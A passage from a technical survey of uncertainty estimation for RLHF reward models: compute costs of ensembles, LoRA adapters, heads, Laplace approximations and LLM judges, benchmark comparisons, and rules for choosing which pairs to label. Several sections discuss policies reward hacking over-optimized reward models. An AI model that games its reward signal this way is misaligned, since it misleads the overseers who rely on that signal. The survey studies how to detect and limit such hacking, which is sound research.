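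But adapters don't reduce the number of forward passes. Each one changes the output of the first layer, so every later layer receives different inputs and must run again for each adapter. The stored results for a shared prompt also differ between members. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), which uses five adapters on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, runs the prompt once per adapter and keeps a separate cache for each. With 20 members, the number suggested earlier for ranking comparisons, full copies would need 320 GB and adapters less than 18 GB, but both would take about 410 seconds for the batch.

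Adapters should lose most of their speed advantage over full models on a batch of 1,024 long responses, because the batch already keeps the GPU busy. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) compared 16 adapters with 16 full image classifiers on one GPU and found that the adapters used about one-ninth of the memory and ran over 5 times faster, but the speed test used one image at a time. A single image leaves most of a GPU idle, so the adapters could run side by side in little extra time, while the full models ran one after another. In training, with batches of 32 images, the two ensembles took about the same time.

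Methods that learn a distribution over one adapter's weights have the same limitation. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports peak training memory only 0.3% above ordinary LoRA's, but it estimates uncertainty from several sampled sets of weights, and each sample needs its own pass.

Putting adapters only in the upper layers reduces compute. If eight members share the first 27 of 36 layers, the batch takes 0.75 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.75 backbone passes per response instead of 8. However, the estimate then leaves out any uncertainty about the shared layers.

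### Heads and the Laplace matrix

A head with two hidden layers of width 128 has 541,057 parameters, so 20 heads have 10.8 million, or 0.14% of the model. The heads run once per response, on the final embedding, whereas the backbone runs on all 500 tokens. For the whole batch, the heads use 22 billion operations, fewer than the backbone uses for two tokens. Even the hundred larger heads of Asghari and colleagues would add only about 0.01% to the number of operations.

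The Laplace matrix has 4,096² entries, about 16.8 million, which take up 67 MB at 32 bits. Computing the uncertainty of each of the 7,680 pairs separately would take 258 billion operations. It's cheaper to stack the 16 embeddings for a prompt into a matrix Φ and compute

G = ΦH⁻¹Φᵀ

The variance of the comparison between responses i and j is then Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. Computing the variances for all 120 pairs this way takes 16 matrix-vector products, which reduces the batch total to about 35 billion operations.

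*RewardUQ* used a machine with four GPUs and 378 GB of memory. It tested small heads on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but tested LoRA ensembles and dropout only up to 4 billion because of the computation they required.

### Dropout before a vocabulary layer

Dropout just before a scalar reward head adds almost no computation, because each mask requires only one more dot product. With dropout throughout the backbone, 20 masks require 20 full passes. The DPO version in *RewardUQ* also has its only dropout layer after the backbone, but each mask takes more computation than with a scalar head because the next layer has to score every token in the vocabulary.

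For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that layer takes

2 × 4,096 × 150,000 ≈ 1.2 billion operations

per response token and mask. The whole vocabulary is necessary because the probability of one token depends on the scores of all the others. Twenty masks therefore take about 25 billion operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the backbone. Over the batch, the masks add 10 quadrillion operations to the backbone's 8.2.

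The implicit reward also requires the probability of each response under the starting policy. Computing it takes a second 8-billion-parameter model and another 8.2 quadrillion operations, but developers can skip this pass if they sampled the responses from the starting policy and kept the probabilities. The vocabulary scores for all tokens and masks would take up about 2.5 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, so the software has to process them in small pieces and keep only the log-probability of each response.

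### Judges pay for every pair

A reward model scores 1,024 responses and gets all 7,680 comparisons by subtracting scores. A pairwise judge needs a separate call for each comparison. If an 8-billion-parameter judge reads 1,000 tokens per call, including the instructions, and writes 300, judging every pair in both orders takes 15,360 calls and 20 million tokens. This requires 39 times the arithmetic of scoring the batch once.

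Writing is also slow because the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights from its memory for each token. At an assumed 3 terabytes per second, 300 tokens take at least 1.6 seconds, while a reward model scores a response in about 0.02 seconds. Running many comparisons together lets them share each read of the weights but doesn't make any one of them finish sooner.

Few developers would need the judge to compare every pair. If an estimator that uses less compute first picks one pair per prompt, judging those 64 pairs in both orders takes 2.7 quadrillion operations, a third of the compute needed to score the batch. If a judge already supplies the rewards, prompting it to output a confidence level adds only a few tokens to each call.

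### Keeping the estimate current

After annotators label one pair for each prompt, the estimator has to learn from 64 new comparisons. A full fine-tuning step takes about three times as many operations per token as a forward pass. A LoRA step takes about twice as many as a forward pass, because it doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights.

| Estimator | Operations to learn from 64 labels |
|---|---|
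| Single reward model, or DPO policy with dropout | 3.1 quadrillion |
| 5 full copies | 15 quadrillion |
| 8 LoRA adapters | 16 quadrillion |
| 20 heads on a fixed backbone | 8 billion |
| Laplace matrix, quick update | 4 billion |
| Laplace matrix, recomputed with curvature weights | 2.2 trillion |

The heads are so cheap because the embeddings are already available from scoring. A prompted judge needs no update.

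At this size, the computation *RewardUQ* saves by leaving out the curvature weights hardly justifies the distortion. With 62,000 comparisons, recomputing and inverting the matrix takes about a quarter of the operations needed to score one response, if the developer has stored the embedding differences, which take up about 0.5 GB. The developer can therefore easily recompute the matrix after every batch.

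This changes if the backbone keeps learning, because all 62,000 comparisons then have to be run through it again. That takes 41 minutes, as long as scoring 121 batches. Asghari and colleagues avoid the rerun by training the heads only on the newest batch after each backbone update. A Laplace approximation has no equally simple shortcut, since its matrix is a sum over all past comparisons.

### How many labels an estimator has to save

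Annotators' pay varies widely, so it's easiest to start with the time per comparison, which Gleave and Irving assume is five minutes. At assumed prices of $30 for an hour of annotation and $3 for an hour of GPU time, a comparison costs $2.50, the same as 50 minutes on a GPU. The next table sums the extra time for scoring and updating, relative to a single reward model, and converts it into the equivalent number of labels.

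| Estimator | Extra GPU time per batch | Extra cost | Labels to save out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 full copies | 113 s | $0.09 | 0.04 |
| 8 LoRA adapters | 178 s | $0.15 | 0.06 |
| 20 heads or Laplace matrix | under 0.01 s | under $0.00001 | practically 0 |
| 20 dropout masks | 46 s | $0.04 | 0.02 |
| Judge, every pair in both orders | 799 s | $0.67 | 0.27 |

At these prices, even the judge pays for itself if it saves one label in every four batches. If real systems are ten times slower than the budget assumes, the judge has to save about three labels per batch, and the full copies have to save less than half a label. The initial training of four more full copies on 62,000 comparisons takes only about eight GPU-hours, which cost as much as ten labels. For a developer who pays people to compare responses, memory and waiting time are therefore stronger reasons than the compute bill to avoid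 an expensive estimator.

The choice of estimator matters more when labels are cheaper. If a comparison takes 30 seconds and an annotator earns $10 an hour, a label costs about 8 cents, the price of 100 seconds of GPU time. To break even, the judge then has to save eight labels out of 64, and the full copies have to save about one.

If the labels come from a model, an estimator that needs a lot of compute may never save as much as it uses. An 8-billion-parameter judge can label a pair, in both orders, in about 0.1 seconds of GPU time. To break even, five full copies would have to save more than 1,000 of these labels per batch of 64, which is impossible. With a labelling model 50 times larger, they would have to save the labels for about a third of the batch. Twenty small heads break even in both cases if they save a thousandth of a label per batch.

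## How the estimators compare, and what happens on unfamiliar data

Twenty small heads or a Laplace matrix add almost no compute to a reward model, so most developers would choose one of them unless the estimators that need more compute are clearly better. *RewardUQ* (February 2026), the broadest comparison so far, tests the estimators on data from a new source, which is a mild form of distribution shift. There is less evidence on new domains, and even less on the outputs of a policy trained against the reward model.

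### Four estimators on one benchmark

One of the estimators the study compares is the Bayesian linear head, a last-layer Laplace approximation without the curvature weights. β sets the width of the bounds.

| Estimator | Source of the spread | What training changes | Largest backbone | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 heads | Heads only | 32 billion | 2 |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters | Adapters and heads | 4 billion | Not stated |
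| Dropout in a DPO policy | 20 masks | The whole policy | 4 billion | 2 |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace matrix | One head | 32 billion | 0.5 |

The researchers used two series of backbones. The first was Qwen3, a family of general language models, in sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The second was Skywork-Reward-V2, which consists of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that its developers tuned on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained each estimator on three datasets in turn: UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons labeled by an AI model), a preference dataset from Skywork (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 language model (273,000). They always tested on RewardBench, which has four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. They averaged each metric over the four categories and calculated the ranking score from the averages.

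No estimator had the best ranking score in every setting. On the general Qwen3 backbones, the head ensemble and the Bayesian linear head did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, probably because they rely on a fixed embedding that training can't improve. Both did considerably better on the Skywork backbones. The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it trailed the head ensemble on UltraFeedback, so the study doesn't recommend a single method.

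The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of estimator. The Skywork backbones gave higher accuracy and more predictions that were both confident and right. This is good evidence for starting from a tuned backbone, but weaker evidence that tuning improves the uncertainty estimates, because the ranking score rewards accuracy directly. The tuned backbones had also learned from about 420 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, so RewardBench was probably more familiar to them.

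Increasing model size brought diminishing returns. The share of predictions that were confident and right grew with size, but the share that were confident and wrong fell more slowly. *RewardUQ* attributes this to overconfidence in larger models. The smallest models mostly gave probabilities near 0.5, and were slightly overconfident when their probabilities were further from 0.5.

The head ensemble's bound calibration error rose sharply on the general Qwen3 backbone with 32 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign of overfitting. There is no Skywork backbone of that size, so we don't know whether tuning would have prevented this. We also don't know whether LoRA or dropout would have had the same problem.

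### Why the ranking is fragile

The methods are hard to compare because they use different values of β, and the ranking score depends on how wide the bounds are. For example, suppose a calibrated reward model makes 300 predictions. One response leads by 0.5 points in 100 of them, by 1 point in another 100 and by 2 points in the last 100, so the model is right 62, 73 and 88 times respectively. Every response has an uncertainty of 0.3. A prediction counts as confident if the lead is larger than the sum of the two half-widths, which is 0.6β.

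| β | Confident predictions | Share of these that are right | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 88% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 200 | 81% | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 74% | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The rewards and uncertainties are the same in every row. But the study's ranking score, with α = 0.2, is higher at β = 0.5 than at β = 2, even though the narrower bounds mark no predictions as doubtful.

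The Bayesian linear head had the smallest stated β. Leaving out the curvature weights already halves its uncertainty where predictions are close to 0.5 and data is plentiful. Its bounds there extend only about a quarter of a standard deviation on either side of the reward, compared with two for the head ensemble. In directions that the data doesn't cover, however, the small prior term makes the bounds very wide. Some of the method's lead may therefore come from how often its predictions were confident rather than from how well it identified which predictions were reliable. Comparing the methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on β, would settle this.

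The hyperparameter search also complicates the comparison. The researchers chose the settings for each backbone on UltraFeedback and list only one set per backbone, so they apparently reused them for the other two datasets. The head ensemble did better than the Bayesian linear head on UltraFeedback but worse on the other two datasets, so it may need more tuning. It has three settings, and the search turned off the centring penalty for three of the ten backbones, even though the paper describes centring as crucial.

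A Laplace approximation may also do better than an ensemble of linear heads. Banerjee and colleagues trained only the linear heads of their ten reward models and kept the 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone frozen. The variance of the reward across the heads ranged from 3 to 14. Score differences also varied substantially, so the variance can't come only from arbitrary constants added to the rewards. But with a frozen backbone and enough noisy comparisons, the loss of a linear head has a single minimum, and all the heads would converge to it if trained for long enough. Their spread must therefore come largely from the random starting weights and from stopping early. The spread is still somewhat informative, because training changes the heads least in directions that the data hardly covers. However, its size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, which don't affect a Laplace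 approximation around fully trained weights.

The comparison also leaves out several estimators. It has no ensemble of full models, no epinet with prior networks and no generative judge.

### A comparison on absolute scores

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose another estimator and report that it does better than dropout and ensembles. It learns from scores for single responses instead of comparisons. The scores are for helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. The method works as follows:

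1. Start from a reward model based on Llama 3, and train a small head to output a series of quantiles of the score, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of scores fall below. For the 90% quantile, the loss penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.
2. Set aside 20% of the training data. For each response in it, count how many neighbouring gaps between quantiles it takes to cover the true score, always choosing the narrowest block.
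3. Find the number of gaps that covers the true score for 90% of these responses.
4. For a new response, use the median as the reward and the width of the narrowest block with that many gaps as the uncertainty.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to guarantee how often an interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds on average over responses from the same distribution as the held-out data.

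Pan and colleagues tested each estimator by measuring the reward error on the half of the test responses to which it assigned the lowest uncertainty. The table shows the results for UltraFeedback. R² is the share of the variance in the true scores that the predictions explain. The last column follows from the other two, because the error divided by the variance of the true scores equals 1 − R².

| Method | Mean squared error | R² | Variance of the true scores |
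|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 1.48 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 0.95 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Ensemble | 0.47 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| Quantile method | 0.38 | 0.79 | 1.9 |

The error on the responses the ensemble selected is only a third of the error on a random half, mostly because their true scores were close together. The variance of those scores fell by almost as much as the error, so R² improved only from 0.56 to 0.63. On all three datasets, the quantile method has the highest R², and the ensemble's R² is slightly higher than dropout's.

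The result doesn't show that the quantile method is better at finding gaps in the training data. The width of its intervals reflects disagreement among annotators, as does the variance from a mean-and-variance head. The test favours methods that measure this disagreement because its errors include label noise, so even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could score worse.

The ensemble is also probably weaker than the name "deep ensemble" suggests. All the methods used the same backbone with a small head, and the backbone was probably frozen, since training could run for up to 600 epochs and would hardly be practical otherwise. If so, the ensemble's members differ only in their heads. The list of methods also includes a variational last layer, which learns a Gaussian distribution over the final weights and is closely related to the Laplace approximation, but it is missing from the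 results.

The experiment also does not test unfamiliar data, because the training and test responses come from the same datasets. Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but they report no policy training, which they leave to future work. They acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make the intervals unreliable.

### A new benchmark

RewardBench was a modest distribution shift for the estimators in *RewardUQ*. The calibration error was typically below 0.10 and the bound calibration error below 0.04, compared with limits of 0.05 and 0.01 in the search on UltraFeedback. Errors near 0.10 and 0.04 would be about two and four times those limits. These figures don't include the sharp rise in error for the head ensemble at 32 billion parameters.

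The averages over RewardBench's four categories could hide larger problems in individual categories. For example, an estimator might be well calibrated on chat but badly overconfident on reasoning. A developer whose policy will mostly write code or solve math problems should look at the reasoning results separately.

### Carrying a judge's correction to a new domain

Little evidence shows how reward-model estimators behave in a new domain. Gleave and Irving's ensembles did not reduce the number of labels needed on news summaries, but they had failed to do so on familiar data too. The best evidence for generative judges is *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a September 2026 study of whether a correction fitted in one domain still works in another.

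The comparison covers 13 judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summarization and yes-or-no questions. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and writes a number between 0 and 1 for how correct the candidate is. The researchers fitted a correction on 24 labelled answers from one domain and tested it on 24 answers from another. They also tried fitting it on 16 other labelled answers from the new domain.

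They compared Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the confidence by a and adds b, with temperature scaling, which only divides the log-odds by T. The table gives results for the eight main judges, which have 1 to 7 billion parameters. The first column shows the correction, and the last shows how often it made the Brier score worse than no correction.

| Correction | Labels | Average Brier score | Cases made worse |
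|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.41 | – |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.36 | 34% |
| Temperature | One other domain | 0.27 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.25 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 from the new domain | 0.28 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new domain | 0.24 | 9% |

The uncorrected judges did much worse than a judge that always outputs 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25, and even the best correction barely improved on 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the judges' outputs less extreme. The corrections hardly changed how well the judges could tell right answers from wrong ones, and their average AUROC was only 0.61 before correction.

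The 34% and 9% figures emphasized in the paper come from different types of correction and different sources of labels. With temperature scaling, using labels from the new domain reduces the share of cases made worse only from 13% to 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. With Platt scaling, the share falls from 34% to 12%.

Platt scaling transfers poorly to new domains because b reflects how often the judge was right in the old domain. In about a fifth of the fits, a was practically zero, so every answer got the same probability, roughly the share of correct answers in the old domain. If that share was 90% but only 40% of the answers in the new domain are correct, a constant 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.49. When the confidence is uninformative, temperature scaling instead moves every probability towards 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 in any domain.

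For better judges, a correction fitted in another domain can be worse than no correction. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score of 0.30 before correction. Platt scaling fitted in another domain raised it to 0.32 and made 55% of the cases worse, while using 16 labels from the new domain lowered it to 0.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only large commercial model in the study, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.28 with the correction from another domain and fell to 0.18 with the 16 labels. This is a single judge, but the pattern makes sense because a correction meant for different data can do more harm to a judge that is already well calibrated.

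In this study, the difference in accuracy between two domains (the share of candidate answers that are correct) did not reliably predict whether a correction would carry over from one to the other. The correlation between this gap and the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different language model wrote the answers. For example, a judge might give half of the answers a probability of 0.25 and the rest 0.75. In the old domain these probabilities are exactly right, but in the new one the answers given 0.25 are correct 75% of the time, and those given 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Half of the answers are correct in each domain, so the gap is zero, but every probability is wrong by 0.5 in the new domain.

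Reweighting the old examples to resemble the new domain didn't help either. The reweighted correction had the same Brier score as ordinary Platt scaling. A simple text classifier could tell the domains apart almost perfectly, so there were hardly any similar examples to give more weight to. Outputs of a heavily optimized policy would pose the same problem if nothing like them appears in the labelled data.

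Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same, so any threshold needs to be reset after a correction. In one test, the researchers accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 and gave a fixed penalty for each answer left undecided. Platt scaling with labels from the other domains pushed many confidences below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

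In these results, the judges assessed correctness with a reference answer to compare against. The results could differ for preferences between two open-ended responses. The samples are also small. Platt scaling fits two numbers to 24 labels, so part of its poor performance may be noise that a hundred labels would have removed.

### Outputs selected or trained against the reward model

The hardest shift comes from training a policy against the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that good predictions on the original distribution don't guarantee good behaviour on the distribution the trained policy produces.

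Best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, is a mild version of this. Yang and colleagues give a formula for how far it moves the output distribution from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The estimated KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original policy is 1.8 for n = 16, 3.2 for n = 64 and 8.4 for n = 12,500, the largest sample in the best-of-n experiment. Later work showed that these figures are upper bounds. The over-optimized reinforcement learning policies of Zhai and colleagues had divergences of roughly 50 to 100. The two kinds of optimization change outputs in different ways, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but an estimator that works for best-of-n could easily fail after long reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues claim in their conclusion that Laplace on LoRA weights also helps in reinforcement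 learning, but their results section covers only best-of-n.

They also summarize an earlier comparison, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. In best-of-n selection, LoRA ensembles helped about as much as ensembles of full models, while ensembles that differed only in the last layer helped little. This fits the results for the general Qwen3 backbones, where adapters also did better than heads. The good results with heads on tuned backbones may therefore not extend to optimized outputs.

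Some newer methods measure unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a small network to predict the features that a frozen network computes for familiar responses. The small network's prediction error on a new response is the uncertainty estimate. Penalizing this error reduced reward hacking in best-of-n selection. The method needs no further training once the policy is in use.

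*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty for reinforcement learning from a bound on the reward error. Suppose the reward is a linear function of a vector h that the reward model computes for each response, and the learned weights are wrong by an unknown vector Δ. Let Σ be the covariance of h over outputs of the starting policy, with an average of zero for simplicity. The mean squared error on those outputs is then ΔᵀΣΔ. If this is at most B, the error on any new output satisfies

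|Δᵀh| ≤ √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

The second factor is how far the new output is from ordinary ones. If h has 64 entries, ordinary outputs have a root-mean-square distance of 8. With √B = 0.2, the bound is 1.6 for an output at that distance and 8 for an output five times as far away. The bound is loose even for ordinary outputs, where the typical error is 0.2, so it is more useful for comparing outputs than for estimating their error.

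Like the embedding-based measure U of Zhang, Ton and colleagues, both methods measure how unusual a response is, not how much information the labels provide about it. More labels on similar responses would reduce the true uncertainty but not these estimates, unless the developer also updated the reference data. The estimates are therefore better for flagging unusual responses during training than for choosing which responses to label.

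For ensembles, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that a policy quickly finds responses that fool some members but not all. Disagreement between members can reveal these errors, but not the errors that all members share, which Eisenstein and colleagues found after training against ensembles. As a test, the paper correlates the ensemble's spread with the amount of reward hacking during training. As with U, the two could correlate simply because both rise as training goes on.

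The next table shows what researchers have measured for each estimator. A dash means that nobody seems to have published such a test.

| Estimator | New benchmark or domain | Best-of-n selection | Outputs of a trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of full models | News summaries | Quality of the picks; share of overrating that a second model reveals | Average spread; examples of shared errors |
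| LoRA ensemble | RewardBench, up to 4 billion parameters | Quality of the picks | Average spread as the policy moves away from its start |
| Small heads | RewardBench, up to 32 billion parameters | Quality of the picks | Quality of the policy only |
| Last-layer Laplace | RewardBench, up to 32 billion parameters | – | – |
| Laplace on LoRA weights | – | Quality of the picks; size of the penalty | – |
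| Distance between embeddings | – | – | Relation to the reward error over a training run |
| Dropout in a DPO policy | RewardBench, up to 4 billion parameters | – | – |
| Judge's written confidence | Several benchmarks; eight domains | – | – |
| Judge's verdict probabilities | Several benchmarks | – | Calibration on mathematics answers |

The hardest case is therefore largely untested for the two estimators that need the least compute. Asghari and colleagues trained a policy alongside their hundred heads but measured only the policy's quality. The closest evidence for the last-layer Laplace approximation concerns the embedding distance U.

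Even where measurements exist, they are mostly averages over many outputs, which can hide the errors that matter. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with four responses to a request for a brief, practical tip. A good response gets a reward of 8, a long and repetitive one gets 20, and the average of the four is 9. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The good response gets −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, so training discourages the first and strongly encourages the second. Preventing this, or choosing the right response to send to an annotator, requires an estimator that can single out one response in the group. A rise in the average spread doesn't show that an estimator can do this.

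## Using the estimate to ask for human labels

Suppose a reward model has compared each of 10,000 outputs with an ordinary response to the same prompt, and annotators would disagree with its choice in 2,000 cases. The developer can afford 1,000 labels. Labelling at random finds about 200 of these errors. If the reward model is wrong on 35% of the tenth that the estimator rates most uncertain, labelling that tenth finds 350 errors, as many as 1,750 random labels would. At the $2.50 per label assumed earlier, each error costs $7.14 to find instead of $12.50.

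Even with a useful estimator, the other 9,000 outputs in this invented example still contain 1,650 errors, a rate of 18% compared with 20% at the start. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from the reward model applying what it learns from the labels to unlabelled outputs.

### Three decisions

An uncertainty estimate can help a developer decide:

- whether to ask anyone at all, or to trust the reward model's score;
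- which prompt to ask about, when there are more prompts than labels;
- which two responses to show the annotator, when the policy has written many for the same prompt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also covers which annotator to ask, since people differ in reliability and expertise. It describes a method that picks the conversation and the annotator together using a D-optimal criterion, which favours the queries that most shrink the set of plausible reward models.

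Nearly all the experiments with language models test only the choice of responses. They collect one label for every prompt, so the estimate can make each label more useful but is never used to skip one.

### Rules for choosing

The simplest rules for deciding whether to ask for a human label are based on the uncertainty of each comparison. A threshold rule sends a comparison to an annotator if its uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit, so the number of labels varies from batch to batch. A top-fraction rule sorts each batch by uncertainty and sends, say, the highest tenth, which keeps the number of labels constant.

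The developer samples several responses to a prompt and scores them all with an ensemble of heads. These are the main rules for choosing which pair of responses to label.

**Maximum variance.** For every pair, compute the preference probability under each head. Pick the pair with the largest variance across heads.

**Double Thompson sampling** draws one head at random and takes its highest-scoring response, then does the same with another head. If the two responses are the same, it draws again, and after a fixed number of failures it picks the second response at random.

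Two methods choose pairs of responses with a **large predicted gap** in score. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws one head and takes its highest-scoring response, then draws another head and takes its lowest-scoring response. DeltaUCB, a version without random draws, gives each response an upper and a lower bound and picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper bound and the other's lower bound.

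An example with four responses and four heads shows how much the rules differ.

| Response | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

The maximum-variance rule picks C and D. Two heads give C a 0.88 probability of beating D and two give it 0.12, so the variance is 0.145, compared with 0.053 for A and B. Double Thompson sampling picks A and B, because every head ranks one of them first. DeltaUCB, with bounds one standard deviation from the mean, picks B and D.

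A label on C and D teaches the reward model the most, but only about two bad responses. A label on A and B helps identify the best response. A label on B and D will probably just confirm what every head already predicts, since B's average probability of winning is 0.92.

### Finding the best response

In February 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues reported what they believed were the first substantial savings from such rules in language-model training. For each prompt, a rule picked two of 100 responses from Gemini Nano, and the simulated annotator chose between them. The reward model learned from 32 new labels at a time. To measure progress, the researchers had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the simulated annotator compared each pick with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

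The maximum-variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random sampling of pairs reached with 30,000. It also clearly beat the best rule without an uncertainty estimate, which favours responses with high predicted rewards.

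The tenfold figure should be interpreted cautiously. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,200 comparisons, and performance levelled off under every rule. When a curve is nearly flat, a small difference in quality corresponds to a large difference in the number of labels.

### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

Asghari and colleagues matched the result of offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their system changes several things at once, so the saving can't all be due to the uncertainty estimate. They compare four procedures:

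1. Offline training collects all the labels on responses from the starting policy, then trains the reward model and the policy.
2. Periodic training collects labels in rounds of 400 batches, each with responses from the latest policy, and retrains from scratch after every round.
3. Online training updates the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses and asks about two of them at random.
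4. Information-directed exploration is online training with the hundred extra heads, which pick the pair with the highest variance.

The last two procedures are the only pair that differ mainly in the uncertainty estimate. Their main heads also differ, but the researchers say that change didn't help the other procedures. The paper plots both procedures as curves and calls the gains from online learning and from uncertainty "enormous". However, the tenfold saving is for the whole system, and the paper gives no number for uncertainty alone.

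Earlier online training methods collapsed after some number of batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to the signal that determines how much to reinforce the policy's response. This fix is separate from the heads, and a developer who copied only the heads could easily get worse results than the paper reports.

The paper's 1,000-fold figure is an extrapolation. The researchers fit the win rate after n labels with

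w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

separately for offline training and for information-directed exploration. By these curves, a million labels under the new system would match a billion labels offline. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the projection extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000.

Such a projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. The ratio of labels the two systems need to reach the same win rate grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ is the new system's exponent and b₂ the offline one. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b₁/b₂ is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be only about 230. The measured tenfold saving in labels is a better guide to what a developer might get, though it depends on a simulated annotator.

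### When uncertainty does worse than chance

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested the rules in a different way and got almost the opposite ranking. The researchers collected responses to each prompt from 30 open-weight models of different sizes and used each rule to pick two. A large language model rated both responses from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average was labeled as preferred. The researchers then trained two new 8-billion-parameter models on each rule's comparisons. One was a policy, trained with DPO and tested on four benchmarks, and the other was a reward model.

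The table gives the improvement over the base model in percentage points. Differences below 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models aren't significant, according to the researchers' estimate of the noise.

| Rule | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Maximum uncertainty | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
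| DRTS | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Judge rates all 30, takes best and worst | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large model's response beats small model's, no labels | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The pure-uncertainty rule produced a worse policy than random choice. Its reward model scored 1.9 points higher than the one from random choice, but this was just short of the researchers' threshold for significance. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in the 2024 experiment, did worse than random choice on both measures.

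Different goals probably explain much of the conflict. *RewardUQ* separates work that uses uncertainty to train a better reward model from work that uses it to train a better policy. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured how well a reward model could pick the best of 100 responses, and training on comparisons between strong candidates helps with that. Melikidze and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset. According to their analysis, double Thompson sampling mostly compared two good responses, which gave the new models a weak training signal.

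The pure-uncertainty rule may also have used a bad uncertainty estimate. It picks the pair with the widest probability interval, which it computes by adding separate error bars for the two responses. If arbitrary constants in the heads' scores cause most of the spread, the error bars will be about equally wide for every response to a prompt. The pair with the closest predicted rewards will then have the widest interval, so the rule selects near-ties for labeling. Repeating the test with the variance of the heads' preference probabilities as the uncertainty estimate would show whether this happened.

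The success of the gap rules is not strong evidence for uncertainty estimates either. Choosing the responses the judge rates best and worst works nearly as well without an uncertainty estimate, though it requires ratings of all 30 responses. The study's main comparison also lacks the obvious control of choosing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards and ignoring uncertainty. The last row of the table shows that pairs with a large quality gap can train a good policy with DPO even without any labels, but they don't produce a good reward model.

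With DRTS or DeltaUCB, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons did better than those trained on 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. A developer who mainly wants to correct a reward model can expect to save far fewer labels than the policy results suggest.

### A small test of Laplace

Cercola and colleagues used a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose pairs of responses for human labeling. They drew one set of head weights from the posterior and took the response that scored highest under those weights. For the other response, they scored each candidate on how likely it was to win and how uncertain the comparison would be, standardized both scores, and added them with weights α and 1 − α.

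The reward model had only 70 million parameters, and the labels came from another reward model, PairRM. After 1,400 labels, accuracy averaged over three runs was 56.1% with random pairs and between 57.7% and 59.7% with the Laplace rule, depending on α. After 3,500 labels, accuracy in a single run was 54.9% with random pairs and between 58.7% and 63.5% with the rule.

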